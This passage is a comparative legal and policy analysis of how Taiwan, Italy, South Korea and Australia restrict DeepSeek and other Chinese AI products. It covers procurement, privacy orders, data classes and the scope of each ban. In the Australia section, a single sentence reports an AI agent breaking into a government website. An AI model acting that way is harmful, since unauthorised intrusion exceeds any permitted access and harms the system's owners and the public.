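The ministry sends its findings to agencies as security intelligence instead of publishing a list of banned products. Each agency must then search its systems and work devices and immediately remove any banned product. When the ministry consulted on the draft rules in November 2025, a commenter asked how an agency could ban a product if it was not allowed to share the information with its staff. The ministry promised to clarify the wording.

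Some institutions write their own lists of banned products. *公務機關環境禁用危害國家資通安全產品* (2026), from YunTech, a public university of science and technology, lists DeepSeek, the image generator Dreamina, and the Chinese companies ByteDance and iFlytek. The university says its ban on Chinese brands extends beyond the listed products.

The American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan criticised the draft rules and asked for clearer criteria, protection for the trade secrets in software lists, a chance for suppliers to be heard, and a grace period of at least six months. The consultation had lasted one week, and the chamber wanted 60 days. The Ministry of Digital Affairs replied in *「危害國家資通安全產品審查辦法」草案公開意見徵詢結果* that the rules covered the government's internal affairs, not private business, and only merged the 2019 principles and the 2020 letter, so agencies needed no time to adjust.

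The ministry's argument about the grace period is fair, since agencies had been replacing Chinese products for years. Its argument about hearings is weaker, because a supplier that loses all its government customers has a real interest in the decision and may have trouble appealing a finding that the ministry shares only with agencies. The ministry did say that suppliers could use ordinary administrative appeals where the law allows.

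### Chinese models inside other products

A Chinese model inside a Taiwanese product is harder to classify. In its February 2026 answers, the Ministry of Digital Affairs said that, for practical reasons, agencies in principle only have to ensure that the final product is not a Chinese brand. So a public library could probably use a help-desk chatbot that a Taiwanese firm made by fine-tuning DeepSeek's published model and installed on the library's own computers.

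The rules for cloud services are stricter. Agencies may not use Chinese cloud providers, or any cloud service that runs on Chinese-brand hardware or software. Official data may not be stored in or pass through mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. Contractors and subcontractors may not put mainland Chinese nationals on the team in Taiwan that carries out the contract. If the same firm ran the same chatbot on rented servers and sold the library access to it, the DeepSeek model inside would probably violate the ban on Chinese-brand software. But officials wrote these rules with ordinary software in mind, and the ministry could interpret them differently for AI models.

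### Whom the rules bind

The amended Act changed the position of state enterprises as well as that of infrastructure companies.

| Who | 2019 principles | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Central and local agencies, public schools, administrative corporations | Ban | Ban |
| State-owned enterprises | Ban | The ministry for the industry may restrict or ban |
| Critical infrastructure providers | The ministry supervises them to "refer to" the principles | The ministry for the industry may restrict or ban |
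| Government-funded foundations | Same as infrastructure providers | Same as infrastructure providers, but only for national foundations |
| Public venues that agencies run or contract out | Ban, which agencies must write into contracts or venue rules | Ban for public screens and internet access, where cyber security requires it |
| Other contractors | Duties come from the contract | Duties come from the contract |
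| Ordinary companies and individuals | No rule | No rule |

The ban applies to agencies down to the level of neighbourhood offices, but the Act does not cover the military or the intelligence services. The ban covers phones and computers that agencies issue for work and does not mention employees' own phones.

Under Article 11 of the Act, agencies may not download, install or use a dangerous product. Under Article 27, the ministry for each industry may restrict or prohibit these products at the organisations it oversees. Each ministry writes its own control measures and sends them to the digital ministry for its records, not for approval. Once the digital ministry shares a finding, the industry's ministry must apply its measures but decides how strict they are. An insurer, which answers to the Financial Supervisory Commission, could therefore face a different rule on DeepSeek from a hospital,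 which answers to the health ministry.

This is still stronger than the 2019 arrangement. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that ministries now have clear legal authority to enforce restrictions on infrastructure providers.

The formal rules for state enterprises have loosened. The 2019 principles banned both agencies and state enterprises from using dangerous products, but the Act groups state enterprises with infrastructure providers. The ministries that oversee them may well keep a complete ban. An organisation that is both an agency and a state enterprise follows the stricter rule. For example, the ministry treats Taipei's water utility as an agency.

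Critical infrastructure covers nine fields: energy, water, communications and broadcasting, transport, banking and finance, emergency services and healthcare, government agencies, science and industrial parks, and food. Ministries choose which organizations in these fields count as providers, and the cabinet approves their choices. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that the government notifies each provider in writing but keeps the designations confidential. So a software firm selling an AI tool to a food company may not know whether these rules apply to its customer.

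### Exceptions

An agency may use a dangerous product if its work requires it and there is no alternative. An ordinary office that wants a chatbot would find this test hard to meet, because many non-Chinese chatbots can do the same work. A researcher who wants to study DeepSeek itself could meet it more easily.

A national university that wanted to investigate how DeepSeek censors its answers would need approval first from its own chief information security officer, then from the education ministry's, and finally from the digital ministry. An infrastructure company needs approval only from its own security officer and the ministry for its industry.

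An agency that receives approval must limit the product to a particular place and particular people, and regularly check whether an alternative has become available. It may not use the product to show images or play sound to the public. When the agency no longer needs the product, it must destroy it or seal it away. Agencies approved under the older rules may continue using their products under the same conditions.

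The 2019 version of *各機關對危害國家資通安全產品限制使用原則* was stricter in a way that matters for AI, because it barred exempted products from connecting to official networks or handling official information. The 2022 amendment dropped both conditions and the 2025 rules do not restore them, although the digital ministry can add its own conditions.

It isn't clear whether a laboratory needs this approval to run DeepSeek's downloaded model offline. Tang's description of the ban and the science minister's advice to universities suggest it doesn't, but the 2020 letter covers all Chinese software, which seems to include a downloaded model.

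### Penalties

The Act contains no fine for using a banned product. An official who uses DeepSeek at work faces discipline from their employer, but the ministry's guidance suggests that this is rare. Superiors must have rated the person's security work as poor, counselling must have failed, and the case must be serious. The Act likewise leaves infrastructure companies to discipline their own staff in serious cases.

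The fines in the Act punish other failures by infrastructure providers, state enterprises and the other non-government bodies it covers:

- **Failing to report a cyber security incident:** NT$300,000 to NT$10 million (about US$10,000 to US$327,000). The old maximum was NT$5 million.
- **Failing to make or carry out a security plan, or to meet related duties, after an order to correct the problem:** NT$100,000 to NT$5 million. The old maximum was NT$1 million.
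- **Obstructing an investigation into a major incident:** NT$100,000 to NT$1 million.

A ministry might be able to use the second fine indirectly by requiring providers to include its product controls in their security plans. A company that ignored the controls would then arguably be failing to carry out its plan. In 2023 Lee called for heavy fines for rule-breakers to prove that cyber security was not just for show, but the Act does not provide such fines, at least for using banned products.

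### A wider ban, and changes in 2026

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *關於《資通安全管理法》你可能會好奇的那些事* (2023) explains that the Act does not apply to ordinary companies or individuals. It therefore could not support a ban for the whole population. The government has instead named the Personal Data Protection Act as the test for such a ban. According to the Taipei Times, the cyber institute gave a more specific condition in March 2025, that the app was sending Taiwanese people's personal information to Tencent's servers or ByteDance's platforms.

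That condition is hard to meet while the app's traffic is encrypted. The personal data law allows the authorities to restrict data transfers abroad. A measure based on it would probably apply to DeepSeek's hosted service but not to downloaded copies.

The main restrictions did not change in the first half of 2026. A copy of the Cyber Security Management Act (*資通安全管理法*) printed from the national law database on 7 July still lists September 2025 as the date of the last amendment. The Ministry of Digital Affairs spent those months on the details, including the guidance on Hong Kong companies and the new reporting form. By about May, according to its minutes, it was also drafting model rules and a risk checklist for agencies' use of AI under Taiwan's AI Basic Act. It was also revising the security rules for the infrastructure providers and other non-government bodies it oversees.

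## How have Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek?

Italy and South Korea both used privacy law against DeepSeek's consumer service. Italy's data protection authority issued an order that DeepSeek has only partly obeyed. South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded the company to suspend downloads of its app. Downloads resumed ten weeks later, after DeepSeek changed some of its practices.

Neither measure determines what a ministry may buy or what its staff may use at work. Italy handles that through procurement law, which favours products from friendly countries but does not ban Chinese ones. In South Korea, ministries blocked DeepSeek one by one while the intelligence service was designing a scheme to restrict officials' AI tools according to how sensitive their data is.

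### Italy's order of 30 January 2025

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek's Hangzhou and Beijing companies on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data they collected, from where, why, and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China, according to Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025), the press release of that day. It also asked what information DeepSeek used to train its models. If the company scraped personal data from websites, it had to explain how it informed the people concerned, including those who had never signed up. The Italian news site QuotidianoPiù (2025) reported that the companies had 20 days to answer.

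DeepSeek told the Garante the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The Garante called this reply completely inadequate in *Artificial Intelligence* (Garante Privacy, 2025). It issued its order on 30 January, two days after sending the questions.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali considered it beyond doubt that EU law applied to DeepSeek, and spent only a few lines on the point. DeepSeek's claim that it did not apply was still a real legal argument. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers a company outside Europe if it offers goods or services to people in the EU. The company must evidently intend to serve them, so a website that they can merely open is not enough. DeepSeek had offered its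 app in the Italian app stores, and its website still served registered users in Italy.

The Garante found that DeepSeek had broken several parts of the GDPR:

- It had not cooperated with the authority, because its reply left out the main facts about its data processing (Article 31).
- Its privacy policy was available only in English and lacked required information (Articles 12 to 14).
- The policy did not give a precise legal basis for each use of personal data (Article 6).
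- Without that information, users could not properly exercise their rights, such as the right to have data deleted (Chapter III).
- It stored users' data in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires (Article 32, on security).
- It had not appointed a representative in the EU (Article 27).

A company could correct most of these faults in a few weeks by rewriting its policy and hiring a representative. Storage in China is much harder to correct, and the Garante did not explain in detail why it was a security failure. It also did not cite the GDPR's chapter on sending data abroad, possibly because, under guidance from the EU's privacy regulators, data that a user sends directly to a foreign company does not count as a "transfer". The Berlin data protection commissioner took a different view in June 2025, when she found DeepSeek's transfers to China unlawful and reported the app to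 Apple and Google as illegal content.

The order imposes a "definitive limitation" on processing, which under the GDPR can include a complete ban. It took effect as soon as the companies received it, although the Garante was still investigating and reserved the right to take further measures. A company that disobeys risks a criminal penalty under Italy's privacy code and a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. DeepSeek had 60 days to appeal to an Italian court.

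The Garante did not tell internet providers to block the website. New users had trouble registering at the time, but only because DeepSeek had restricted registrations during what it described as large-scale malicious attacks.

### Delivering the order in Beijing

The Garante had to deliver its order to companies that had no office in Europe, so it turned to the Italian embassy in Beijing, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026). The embassy passed the order to the Chinese foreign ministry but warned that it could not guarantee the ministry would deliver it or even reply. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek had received the order because the companies kept corresponding with the authority about it.

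In its annual report, the Garante credits DeepSeek with partly complying with its order by removing the app from the Italian app stores. But the app was already gone by the day of the order, so DeepSeek removed it in response to the Garante's questions.

DeepSeek did not close the website to Italian users, and told the Garante that it was technically unable to do so. This is hard to believe, because when the Garante took a similar measure against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy, restoring the service about four weeks later. In autumn 2025 DeepSeek also promised another Italian authority that it would recognise visitors with Italian internet addresses and show them terms of use in Italian, and it could block those visitors in the same way.

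DeepSeek's website still answered questions in Italian on 10 December 2025, when officials from Italy's competition authority tried it for a separate case. Anyone in Italy could therefore open DeepSeek in a phone's browser and send the same text to the same servers as before, so the order mainly made it less convenient to use.

The Garante's mid-2026 account of the case mentions no fine or final decision. Greece, Austria and France have opened their own inquiries. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, set up a task force on ChatGPT in 2023 and extended it to other generative AI services in February 2025. The regulators are still discussing DeepSeek in the task force.

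That task force can share information and prepare a common position, but it cannot decide the case. A technology company with a European headquarters normally deals with one lead regulator, often Ireland's. DeepSeek has no European office, so each national authority has its own power over it, and the Italian order has no effect in France.

The Garante has used the same kind of measure against companies that are not Chinese. In February 2023 it provisionally stopped an American company from processing Italians' data through its companion chatbot. In October 2025 it did the same to a company in the British Virgin Islands that runs Clothoff, an app for making fake nude images, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026).

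### The case about false answers

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. It opened a case against DeepSeek on 2 April 2025 and made it public in June. The AGCM objected that DeepSeek did not adequately warn users about hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a chatbot presents as fact. The website had a notice under the chat box, "Generated by AI, for reference only", but it was in English even for people who wrote in Italian. The case did not concern China or personal data.

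DeepSeek cooperated in this case, attending a hearing in September 2025 and proposing commitments that it revised twice. The AGCM accepted them on 16 December and closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. The authority announced the result in its bulletin of 5 January, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026).

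The commitments are binding and have no end date. AGCM (2025) sets out what DeepSeek promised to do within 90 days:

- show a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box and on the registration page
- add a further warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance
- translate its terms of use into Italian
- work on its models to reduce the number of hallucinations

DeepSeek said it would do the last of these by filtering its training data more carefully, training its models further on specialised questions and answers, and giving them access to current sources. It gave no target figure, so the AGCM would find it hard to prove that the company had done too little. The warnings are much easier to check. The AGCM can fine DeepSeek between €10,000 and €10 million for breaking its commitments, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches.

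The Garante declared DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data unlawful, while the AGCM got DeepSeek to give new Italian users a clearer registration page. The AGCM's decision does not mention the Garante's order. The two are legally compatible because the AGCM applied consumer law, which concerns what a company tells its customers. But someone who opens DeepSeek and finds terms and warnings in Italian could easily conclude that the service is lawful in Italy.

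A third regulator, the communications authority AGCom, also claimed the case, arguing that DeepSeek works like a search engine and so comes under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces in Italy. The AGCM disagreed. To show the difference, its officials typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned links about a song by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCom has reserved the right to open its own case.

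The AGCM applied the same standard to the French company Mistral and to Nova AI, a chatbot service run by a Turkish company. Both also made commitments, and the AGCM announced the three results together in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026).

### What binds Italian public buyers

The main procurement rules for an Italian ministry buying an AI tool come from Article 14 of Law 90 of 2024, on cybersecurity, and from a prime minister's decree of 30 April 2025 that implements it. Neither names DeepSeek or bans Chinese suppliers.

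The decree applies to public bodies and to private companies in the "national cybersecurity perimeter", a list of organisations that matter to national security. When they buy certain kinds of technology for uses connected with strategic national interests, they must take a set of security requirements into account. For example, the product should have no known exploitable flaws, encrypt data with up-to-date methods and collect only the data it needs. These requirements apply to products from any country. DeepSeek's phone app would have done badly on them in early 2025, given the old cipher and unencrypted traffic that security researchers found.

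The decree covers a closed list of 22 product categories, including antivirus software, firewalls, routers, security cameras, cloud services and drone control systems (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Decreto del Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri 30 aprile 2025*, 2025). AI models are not on the list, so an AI tool comes under the decree only if it belongs to a listed category, for instance because the supplier sells it as a cloud service. The government amended the list in October 2025 to add 4G and 5G mobile networks, according to Decode39's *Italy locks down its digital, 5G security*.

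Origin matters only when organisations in the perimeter buy security technology for their most important systems. They must then give the same extra points to bids that use products from Italy, other EU countries, NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea or Switzerland.

The bonus is worth 8 points, and a bidder gets all of it or none. In tenders connected with strategic national interests, price may count for no more than 10 per cent of the score, so on the usual 100-point scale the bonus is worth almost as much as offering the lowest price. A Chinese product could still win, but it would have to be clearly better than its rivals.

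In its *Linee guida per l'applicazione dei criteri di premialità* (2025), Italy's cybersecurity agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale, explains how to determine a product's origin. The bidder lists the product's main components and the country where each is made. For a cloud service, the agency counts the country where the data centre is located and does not ask who owns the supplier. A Chinese cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt could therefore earn the bonus, while an American company serving the same customer from Singapore could not. Taiwan, by contrast, defines a Chinese brand by where the company is registered.

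The guidelines are difficult to apply to AI models because the agency wrote them for ordinary software. Suppose an electricity company in the perimeter wants a tool that looks for signs of hacking in its network records, and an Italian firm has built one by fine-tuning DeepSeek's published model. The agency does not say whether the model's weights count as a component, or whether fine-tuning by an Italian firm makes them Italian.

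A model that does the actual detection should count toward the score, though the bidder might also argue that it lies too deep in the product. Only first-level components affect the score. An operating system is included if it performs security functions itself, but not if it merely runs underneath the security software, and the same reasoning should apply to the model. Bidders certify their own lists, and they can lose the contract over a false one if the buyer has included a clause to that effect.

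A rule on cloud services is a firmer obstacle to DeepSeek's hosted service. Cloud services for Italy's public administration need approval from the cybersecurity agency, and one condition is that the provider processes and stores the data in the EU. DeepSeek stores data in China, so its own service could not meet that condition, but a European company could meet it by running DeepSeek's model in a European data centre.

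Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, came into force on 10 October 2025. It added a mild preference on public bodies' purchasing platforms for AI suppliers that keep strategic data in data centres in Italy, and for models whose developers are open about how they trained them. Public bodies must apply this preference without breaking competition law or discriminating between suppliers. An earlier version, which the Senate passed in March 2025, would have required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, but the Chamber of Deputies removed that requirement.

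A town library in Italy could therefore buy a help-desk chatbot built on DeepSeek's published model, provided it met the ordinary rules on purchasing and personal data. The Garante's order is addressed to DeepSeek, not to its users, but a public office has its own duties under the GDPR. If a clerk pasted a citizen's letter into DeepSeek's website, the office would struggle to justify sending personal data to a service that the Garante has declared unlawful.

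### South Korea's suspension of downloads

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek its own questions on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek was more cooperative than it had been in Italy. It appointed a representative in South Korea on 10 February. Four days later it admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law when it launched its service worldwide, and it offered to work with the commission.

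The commission expected the necessary changes to take time, so it recommended that DeepSeek withdraw the app until they were complete. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February. The commission announced the suspension two days later. The website stayed open to everyone, and the commission advised existing users not to enter personal information.

The suspension was formally voluntary, and the commission did not have to deliver an order through an embassy or threaten anyone with prosecution. Unlike the Garante, it was also asking for something DeepSeek could do. Korean law allows a company to store users' data abroad with their consent or, in some cases, if its privacy policy explains the arrangement, so DeepSeek could comply without moving its servers out of China. The Garante had objected to the storage in China itself.

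### What the Korean commission found

The commission reported on 24 April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States during the month the app was available in South Korea. DeepSeek had neither asked for users' consent nor mentioned the transfers in its privacy policy.

The commission's most serious finding was that DeepSeek had sent the text people typed into the chatbot, along with information about their devices and networks, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The commission did not think this required the text of users' questions, and DeepSeek stopped sending it on 10 April.

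The Korean commission could question DeepSeek directly, so its evidence is better than what outside testers could obtain. Taiwan's cyber security institute, for example, could only guess what the app's encrypted traffic contained. The commission's findings show that DeepSeek shared more than its users could have known, but not that ByteDance misused the text or that a Chinese state agency obtained it.

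The commission also found that users could not opt out of having DeepSeek train its models on what they typed. Korean law requires a parent's consent for children under 14, but the commission found that DeepSeek did not check new users' ages. It also found that DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English and did not explain how the company deleted data.

DeepSeek's privacy policy listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the data it collected, and South Korea's National Intelligence Service warned in February that such patterns could identify individuals. DeepSeek later told the commission that it had never collected them, which casts doubt on the policy's claim.

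DeepSeek had corrected several of these faults by the time the commission reported. For example, it had given users a way to keep their conversations out of training and added an age check. The commission told it to destroy the text it had already sent to Volcano, establish a proper legal basis for its transfers abroad, and publish its privacy policy in Korean.

These were recommendations, and the commission did not impose a fine. Under Korean law, though, a company that accepts such a recommendation within ten days is treated as if it had received a formal order. It then has 60 days to report what it has done.

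DeepSeek's app returned to the Korean app stores on 28 April 2025 with a new privacy policy that included a section on Korean law. Users could now refuse some data transfers to other companies, but their conversations still went to servers in China, as the new policy disclosed. The commission had changed what DeepSeek disclosed and some of what it shared, which are the main concerns of privacy law, but it had not removed the risk that worries security officials. It also could not easily check whether a company in Beijing had deleted the old text.

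### Blocks by ministries, police and the nuclear operator

South Korean government offices had by then made their own decisions. In early February, the interior ministry urged care with all AI services and told officials not to enter personal or confidential information, but it did not order them to block anything. The foreign, industry and defence ministries still restricted DeepSeek on their computers, and a day later the police and several other ministries, including finance and unification, announced similar steps.

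The defence ministry blocked DeepSeek on military work computers connected to the internet, while the industry ministry described its own block as temporary. Some officials pointed out that DeepSeek had not yet answered the privacy commission's questions. The National Intelligence Service, which oversees cyber security in public bodies, had also written to agencies asking them to take precautions. On 9 February it accused DeepSeek of collecting too much personal data and of changing its answers depending on the language of the question. The chatbot described kimchi as a Korean dish when asked in Korean, but said it came from China when asked in Chinese.

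Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power's block on AI services in general is easier to enforce than a ban on DeepSeek alone. It may also be more sensible for a nuclear operator, because an engineer who pastes a maintenance report into ChatGPT also sends it to a foreign company. But staff lose useful tools that present little risk when used with public information.

Some private companies followed the ministries, though the law did not require them to. Kakao, which runs South Korea's most popular messaging app and had just announced a partnership with OpenAI, told its employees not to use DeepSeek for work.

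The ministries did not have to lift their blocks when the app returned in April. The privacy commission had considered whether DeepSeek treated its users lawfully, but a defence ministry also has to consider what a foreign government might learn from its staff's questions, even if every user has read and agreed to the privacy policy.

### Classified, sensitive and open data

Blocking websites one at a time is a slow way to govern AI tools, because new ones appear every week. South Korea's intelligence service was already working on a more general approach. Since the late 2000s, most public bodies had kept their internal network separate from the internet, so many officials had two computers on their desks. The separation made it harder for hackers to reach government files, but it also cut off officials' ordinary work from cloud services and AI.

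The intelligence service published draft guidelines for the new scheme, the National Network Security Framework (N2SF), in January 2025 and the first full version at the end of September 2025. Each agency sorts its information and computer systems into three classes and applies security controls suited to each. The class definitions largely follow South Korea's freedom of information law, which lists the kinds of information an agency may withhold from the public.

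| Class | What belongs in it | AI that officials can use with it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | State secrets and information on defence, diplomacy, criminal investigations or people's lives and safety | Only AI that runs inside a closed network |
| Sensitive | Other non-public information, such as personal data, trade secrets and unfinished internal decisions | AI inside a system protected to the same level, such as the agency's own servers |
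| Open | Everything else | Commercial AI services on the internet, with security controls |

The table simplifies the guidelines, which give detailed models for different kinds of work rather than one list of permitted chatbots. A computer system belongs to the class of the most sensitive information it holds, and information may not move to a system of a lower class. A commercial chatbot on the internet counts as an open system, so officials may give it only open information.

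A clerk might have three foreign-language documents to translate. The first is a tourist brochure, which the clerk could paste into a commercial chatbot. The second is a resident's letter containing a name, an address and a medical complaint, so it has to stay on a system for sensitive data. The third is an embassy cable that may not leave the closed network, so the clerk can use AI only if the ministry has installed a model there.

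One of the guidelines' models covers this sort of work. It lets an official use an outside AI service from their internal work computer, through a controlled connection that checks what goes out. The agency must limit who may use the connection, keep records, and filter prompts for information that should not leave. Filters can detect identity numbers quite reliably, but they are less good at detecting when an apparently harmless question reveals a ministry's plans, so the scheme still depends on officials who understand the classes.

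The classes depend on the data, not on the AI developer's nationality. A ministry that used DeepSeek's website for tourist brochures would not break the rule on moving data, but its own block would probably stop it, and agencies also need the intelligence service's security review before they connect new systems. If the ministry installed DeepSeek's published model on a closed server, it would comply with the data rule even for secret documents. The data classes would then do nothing about slanted answers or behaviour planted in the weights, so the security review would have to address them.

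The framework will take years to change daily work because agencies first have to classify information they have never sorted this way. The government began with pilot projects in 2025.

### Chinese components in the national AI project

South Korea also had reason to care about Chinese models because it was funding alternatives to them. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build "independent" Korean foundation models, large general-purpose models that other developers can adapt. The government supplied computing power and data, and planned to drop weaker teams after regular evaluations.

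A dispute over what "independent" meant began on 1 January 2026, when Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean AI company Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its model, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by Zhipu (now Z.ai). He cited a strong similarity between parameters in the two models' normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a manageable range.

Upstage invited critics to a public session the next day and showed them records from its training runs. It argued that normalisation parameters are a tiny part of a model and look alike even in unrelated models. This is a good objection, because such parameters are usually positive numbers that start from the same value, so the standard measure of similarity gives almost any pair a high score. Ko apologised on 3 January for making the allegation without enough checking.

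The complaint against Naver had more substance. Developers noticed that one of its models, which handles images and sound as well as text, used a vision encoder almost identical to that of Qwen 2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder turns an image into numbers the language model can work with. The measured similarity was above 99 per cent, and this time it covered the encoder's main weights. Naver acknowledged using the Qwen encoder and said it had done so to remain compatible with widely used technology, and that it had developed the core of the model itself.

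SK Telecom also faced questions because the published code for running its model resembled DeepSeek's. The company replied that this code was only for running the model and was unrelated to its training.

The ministry announced the results of its first evaluation on 15 January 2026 and dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. NC AI had scored too low. The ministry said Naver had failed the test of independence because it used weights that Alibaba had already trained. Teams could learn from published designs and use open-source software, but they had to start with blank weights and train them themselves. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage went through to the next stage.

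The ministry's rule was only a condition for public funding, so Naver could still sell the model to Korean customers. The ministry mainly wanted Korean companies to be able to build such models without relying on a foreign developer that might later change its licence or stop publishing its work. Security was a lesser issue, because an encoder that runs on Naver's servers sends nothing to Alibaba, and nobody showed that this one contained anything harmful.

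## How does Australia restrict DeepSeek, and whom does the rule bind?

Australia bans DeepSeek's products from federal government systems and devices. The ban took effect on 5 February 2025, the day after a senior official signed it. It binds departments and most agencies, and it covers politicians and their staff when they use government devices. All six states made similar rules. The federal government encouraged but did not require critical infrastructure companies to follow the ban, and it did not restrict private use.

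The ban names one Chinese company. In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI, an American company, broke into an Australian government website.

### The direction of 4 February 2025

The ban is a direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the federal government's security rules for its own departments and agencies. The secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, its most senior civil servant, can issue these mandatory directions after considering advice from the government's technical agencies.

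The secretary, Stephanie Foster, wrote that using DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk" to the government, according to AFP's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI program on govt devices* (2025). Her reasons were that DeepSeek collects a lot of data and that a foreign government could obtain it through "extrajudicial directions", meaning orders that don't go through a court. The government had used the same phrase in August 2018, in a warning to telecoms companies about 5G suppliers that kept out Huawei without naming it. Both of Foster's reasons concern data, so they apply much better to DeepSeek's hosted service than to a downloaded model.

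Agencies had to find DeepSeek on their systems and mobile devices, remove it, stop staff from opening, using or installing it, and report to Home Affairs. They had no grace period, but they were later given until 1 April to remove Kaspersky's software. The difference is reasonable, because an agency can block a chatbot in an afternoon but needs time to replace its antivirus program.

Only an agency with national security or regulatory functions, including compliance and law enforcement, can seek an exemption from the ban, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. The privacy regulator could probably get one to investigate the app, but a press office could not get one for help with drafting. The 2023 direction on TikTok was looser because it let an agency's chief security officer approve the app for any legitimate business reason.

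### Copies of the model on government computers

The ban on "DeepSeek products" does not seem to cover every copy of DeepSeek's models. The South Australian Government (2025) and the Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* both define the term as anything that DeepSeek or its affiliates supply "directly or indirectly". Both exclude open-source language models if the whole codebase is available for inspection, the model runs locally on a government system, and the agency manages the remaining risks. Their wording is almost identical, probably because both took it from the federal direction.

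A government laboratory could therefore run R1 on its own server. However, a strict reading of the first condition might rule this out, because DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and the code to run it but not its training data. The government probably didn't mean to set a condition that almost no open-weight model could meet.

The definition is harder to apply to derived products. The ban would cover a help-desk chatbot that passed questions to DeepSeek's paid interface, because DeepSeek would be supplying it indirectly. If a local software firm fine-tuned R1 and installed it on the agency's own server, the exclusion would probably apply. If the firm instead ran the same chatbot on servers it rented, the exclusion would not apply, because the model would not be on a government system. An official would then have to decide whether a model that DeepSeek gave away and another company changed still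 counts as supplied by DeepSeek.

### Which federal bodies must comply

PSPF directions bind "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which are legally part of the federal government. These include the departments, as well as the Bureau of Meteorology and the Australian Electoral Commission, both of which HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans* lists among the bodies covered. The ban extends to politicians and their staff, according to Startup Daily's *Chinese gen AI app DeepSeek has been banned from Australian government devices* (2025).

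The law firm Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025) explains that the framework is government policy, not legislation. It gets its force from a minister's instruction to the heads of these bodies, and from the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, which bars them from running their agencies in ways inconsistent with government policy. As in Taiwan, a civil servant who ignored the ban would face discipline at work, not a fine.

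Government bodies with a separate legal identity are outside the framework unless the finance minister makes a special order. The national broadcaster ABC, Australia Post and the state-owned broadband company NBN Co are in this group, but all three banned DeepSeek voluntarily. Their security teams had their own reasons to act because the three organisations hold much the same kinds of data as a department, NBN Co runs the country's broadband network, and Australia Post has nearly everyone's address.

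Macquarie University, in Sydney, told staff that any project with federal, state or territory funding was banned from using DeepSeek and asked them to remove it from their devices. The direction contains no such rule for universities. Perhaps the university expected funding agencies to object or thought a broad rule would be easier to explain.

The direction doesn't cover employees' private phones. Andrew Charlton, the government's special envoy for cyber security, said the main risk came from exposing government systems to the app. South Australia's version of the rule also restricts what staff do on their private phones, forbidding them to enter any government information into DeepSeek or use it for government work.

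### The states

New South Wales blocked DeepSeek a few days before the federal government did. The other states acted afterwards and mostly copied the federal rule, though their versions differ somewhat in whom they bind and how strict they are.

Western Australia told agencies to remove DeepSeek and report by 19 February 2025 that they had complied. The WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) states that the state's position does not extend to other AI products. In Tasmania, the premier issued the direction to agency heads, according to a Tasmanian Government letter (2025).

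Victoria's rule allows the head of a public body to depart from it only by giving written reasons to the state's most senior civil servant. Victoria also sets the most detailed conditions for exempt users. An investigator who needs DeepSeek has to use a separate device with no access to official information, log in with a generic email address, enter only public information, and delete the app when the work is finished. With these precautions, the app would collect little information about the investigator or the agency.

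In April 2025, Queensland replaced its separate policies on TikTok and DeepSeek with a single list, to which it added Kaspersky. Under the Queensland Government's *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* (2025), departments must comply, while local councils and state-owned corporations are only "strongly encouraged" to. Some of these corporations generate and distribute electricity, so compliance is voluntary for some power companies.

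### Critical infrastructure companies

The federal government took the same approach to private operators. On 5 February 2025, officials gave infrastructure companies "strong encouragement" to act against DeepSeek too, in a briefing to the Trusted Information Sharing Network, through which the government shares security information with them. The government decided not to use its legal powers to compel them, according to *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers* (Packham, 2025). The Australian security company CyberCX had already advised operators to consider restricting the app, at least temporarily.

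Those powers come from the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which covers 11 sectors, including energy, water, communications, health care and food. The home affairs minister can order an operator to do or stop doing something to reduce a security risk. The minister must first get an adverse security assessment from ASIO (the domestic intelligence agency), try to negotiate with the company in good faith, and be satisfied that no other regulation would solve the problem. Parliament designed this for a serious dispute with a particular company, for example over a foreign contractor with remote access to an electricity grid, so it would be poorly suited to making hundreds of companies block a chatbot.

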